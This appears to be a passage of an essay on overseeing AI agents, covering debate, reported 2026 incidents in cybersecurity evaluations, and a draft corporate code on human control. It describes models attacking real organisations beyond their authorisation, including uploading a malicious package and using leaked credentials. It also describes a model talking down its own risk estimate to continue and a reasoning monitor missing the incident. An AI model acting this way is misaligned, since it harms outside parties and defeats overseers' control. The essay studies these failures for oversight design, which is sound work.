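They also assume that the agent wants what the overseer wants. In the file example, permission to act without asking is worth 0.75 more than always asking. If a badly motivated assistant could use the same permission to do damage worth 50, a 1.5% chance of having such an assistant would cancel the gain.

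### Narrowing the dispute to one observation

When an agent bases its figure on a day of readings, or on an analysis too long for anyone to follow, the overseer needs a way to check a small part of it and learn something about the whole. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one in 2018, called debate. Two AIs defend opposing answers in short statements, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards only the winner. The hope is that lying will be harder than exposing a lie, because a liar has to defend every step while the opponent needs to find only one that fails.

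Suppose the agent claims that 2,400 tonnes entered the plant yesterday and the overseer claims 2,160. The transmitter's log has 1,440 entries, one for each minute. Both state how much they think came in before and after noon. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half again. After at most 11 rounds, they are arguing about a single minute, and the judge can read that entry in the log.

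Someone with a weak case could try to rest it on claims the judge can't check. If the log is missing an hour, the agent could claim that all the extra 240 tonnes came in during that hour. But with the usual 90 tonnes, that would make 330 tonnes in one hour, and the judge may know that the pipe can't carry that much.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei tried debate on images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing pixels one at a time to a judge, itself a simple program. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't change them. The judge named the right digit 88.9% of the time when it saw six pixels from a debate, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.

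In the dispute over the feed, the log itself might be wrong. If the overseer claims that the transmitter reads 10 too high, both parties agree that the log shows 100 for the disputed minute, so reading it can't settle the dispute. They need an observation from outside the log. They could agree that a scale should show about 16.7 tonnes after ten minutes if the agent is right and 15 if the overseer is, and the judge could have the feed weighed.

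The agent might reply that the scale is wrong. The judge could test it with a known weight, but a determined party can always dispute the next observation too. Debate therefore works only if it ends at something the judge can witness and neither party can alter, such as a protected meter. If it doesn't reach that point, the overseer has to decide by weighing probabilities and consequences, and shut or divert the feed if the danger is above the threshold.

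### Models that thought the real world was a simulation

In 2026, several AI models had good evidence that what people had told them was false, but mostly explained the evidence away. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Each test required a model to find secret information on a fictional company's computer. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

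Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, which adds a fourth incident, it no longer takes those statements at face value. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

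The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received, one at a time and without the task. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1%. So the model could recognize signs of real systems, but it interpreted the same evidence differently when it had a task to finish.

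At first, the testers and the model agreed, so an arbitration rule would have had no dispute to settle. The testers believed that the model was offline, and the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The evidence contradicted their shared belief. If the model had reported that a supposedly offline machine was receiving genuine security certificates, a person could have investigated.

Weighing the harm from each possible mistake would have helped even if the model's own estimate had been right. In one replay, the researchers paused Mythos 5 while it was preparing to upload the package and asked how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%. If attacking a real target were only 20 times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished, it should have stopped at any probability above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5%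 a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less. If attacking a real target were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be about 1%, so most of that range would still have been too high.

The exchange also shows a weakness in the rule. An agent that wants to continue can keep lowering its probability estimate until it falls below any threshold, so a person or program with no stake in the task should make the estimate, and should look at the evidence before reading the agent's case. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

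Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. At one point in the replays, adding signs of a real system made the model more likely to note that the target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

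Another model in the incidents, an internal research model, responded well to being allowed to quit. Its assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise. The researchers replayed the run with an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay began at the point where the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay began later, after the model had started to debate whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of runs. Permission to quit seems to work best if the agent has it from the start.

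Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name. The model still had no permission to attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

### Reporting a conflict and acting on it

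Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published as a draft in September 2026, puts human control first. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company's own models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that people can understand, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version to guide its models from 2027.

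Such a rule can be justified even if people are no better than AIs at reading the data, because an agent that resists shutdown only when it is right looks, from outside, much like one that resists because it is mistaken or has something to hide. If the plant's agent followed the draft, it would obey an order from the overseer to leave the feed alone, regardless of what the transmitter showed.

Counting every violation as a failure also addresses part of what went wrong in the simulation incidents, where models took reckless steps to finish a task. It would help less with a model that has concluded that nothing around it is real, since that model may not classify its actions as violations. Woollacott notes that the draft bans offensive cyber operations, but the exercises were designed to have the models attack simulated systems. Such a ban needs a further instruction for cases of doubt, such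 as to treat a system as real until a person confirms that it isn't.

Obedience can lead to large losses when the agent is right. In the example with even odds, an overseer who trusts their own reading leaves the feed open and accepts an expected loss of 6.6 to avoid one of 0.67. Even so, the agent should not override the overseer. Instead, the plant's managers can decide what action to take on a warning before anyone has a reading to defend.

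An agent should always be free to report a conflict, including one between its instructions and what it observes. A report takes little effort, and the overseer can check it. The agent should also be free to pause its own work and ask, if pausing is safe. Shutting the feed affects other people and equipment, so the agent shouldn't have the same freedom to do it. The managers could give the agent that power for this one valve if a person can reverse the decision after a check. But they shouldn't give it that power over a valve that supplies cooling water, where a needless stop could be as dangerous as an ignored warning.

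An agent's power to stop the plant could be abused. An intruder who controlled the agent could shut off the feed every day, and at odds of 20 to 1 the managers would be right to tolerate many false alarms for each real one. They could limit the damage by recording each stop and revoking the power if false alarms became too frequent.

The agent should not have a matching power to restart the feed after the overseer has shut it off. An agent that is rewarded for keeping the plant running has an incentive to report that all is well, so its reassurances are weaker evidence than its warnings. Before restarting the feed, the overseer should have a measurement that the agent couldn't have altered.
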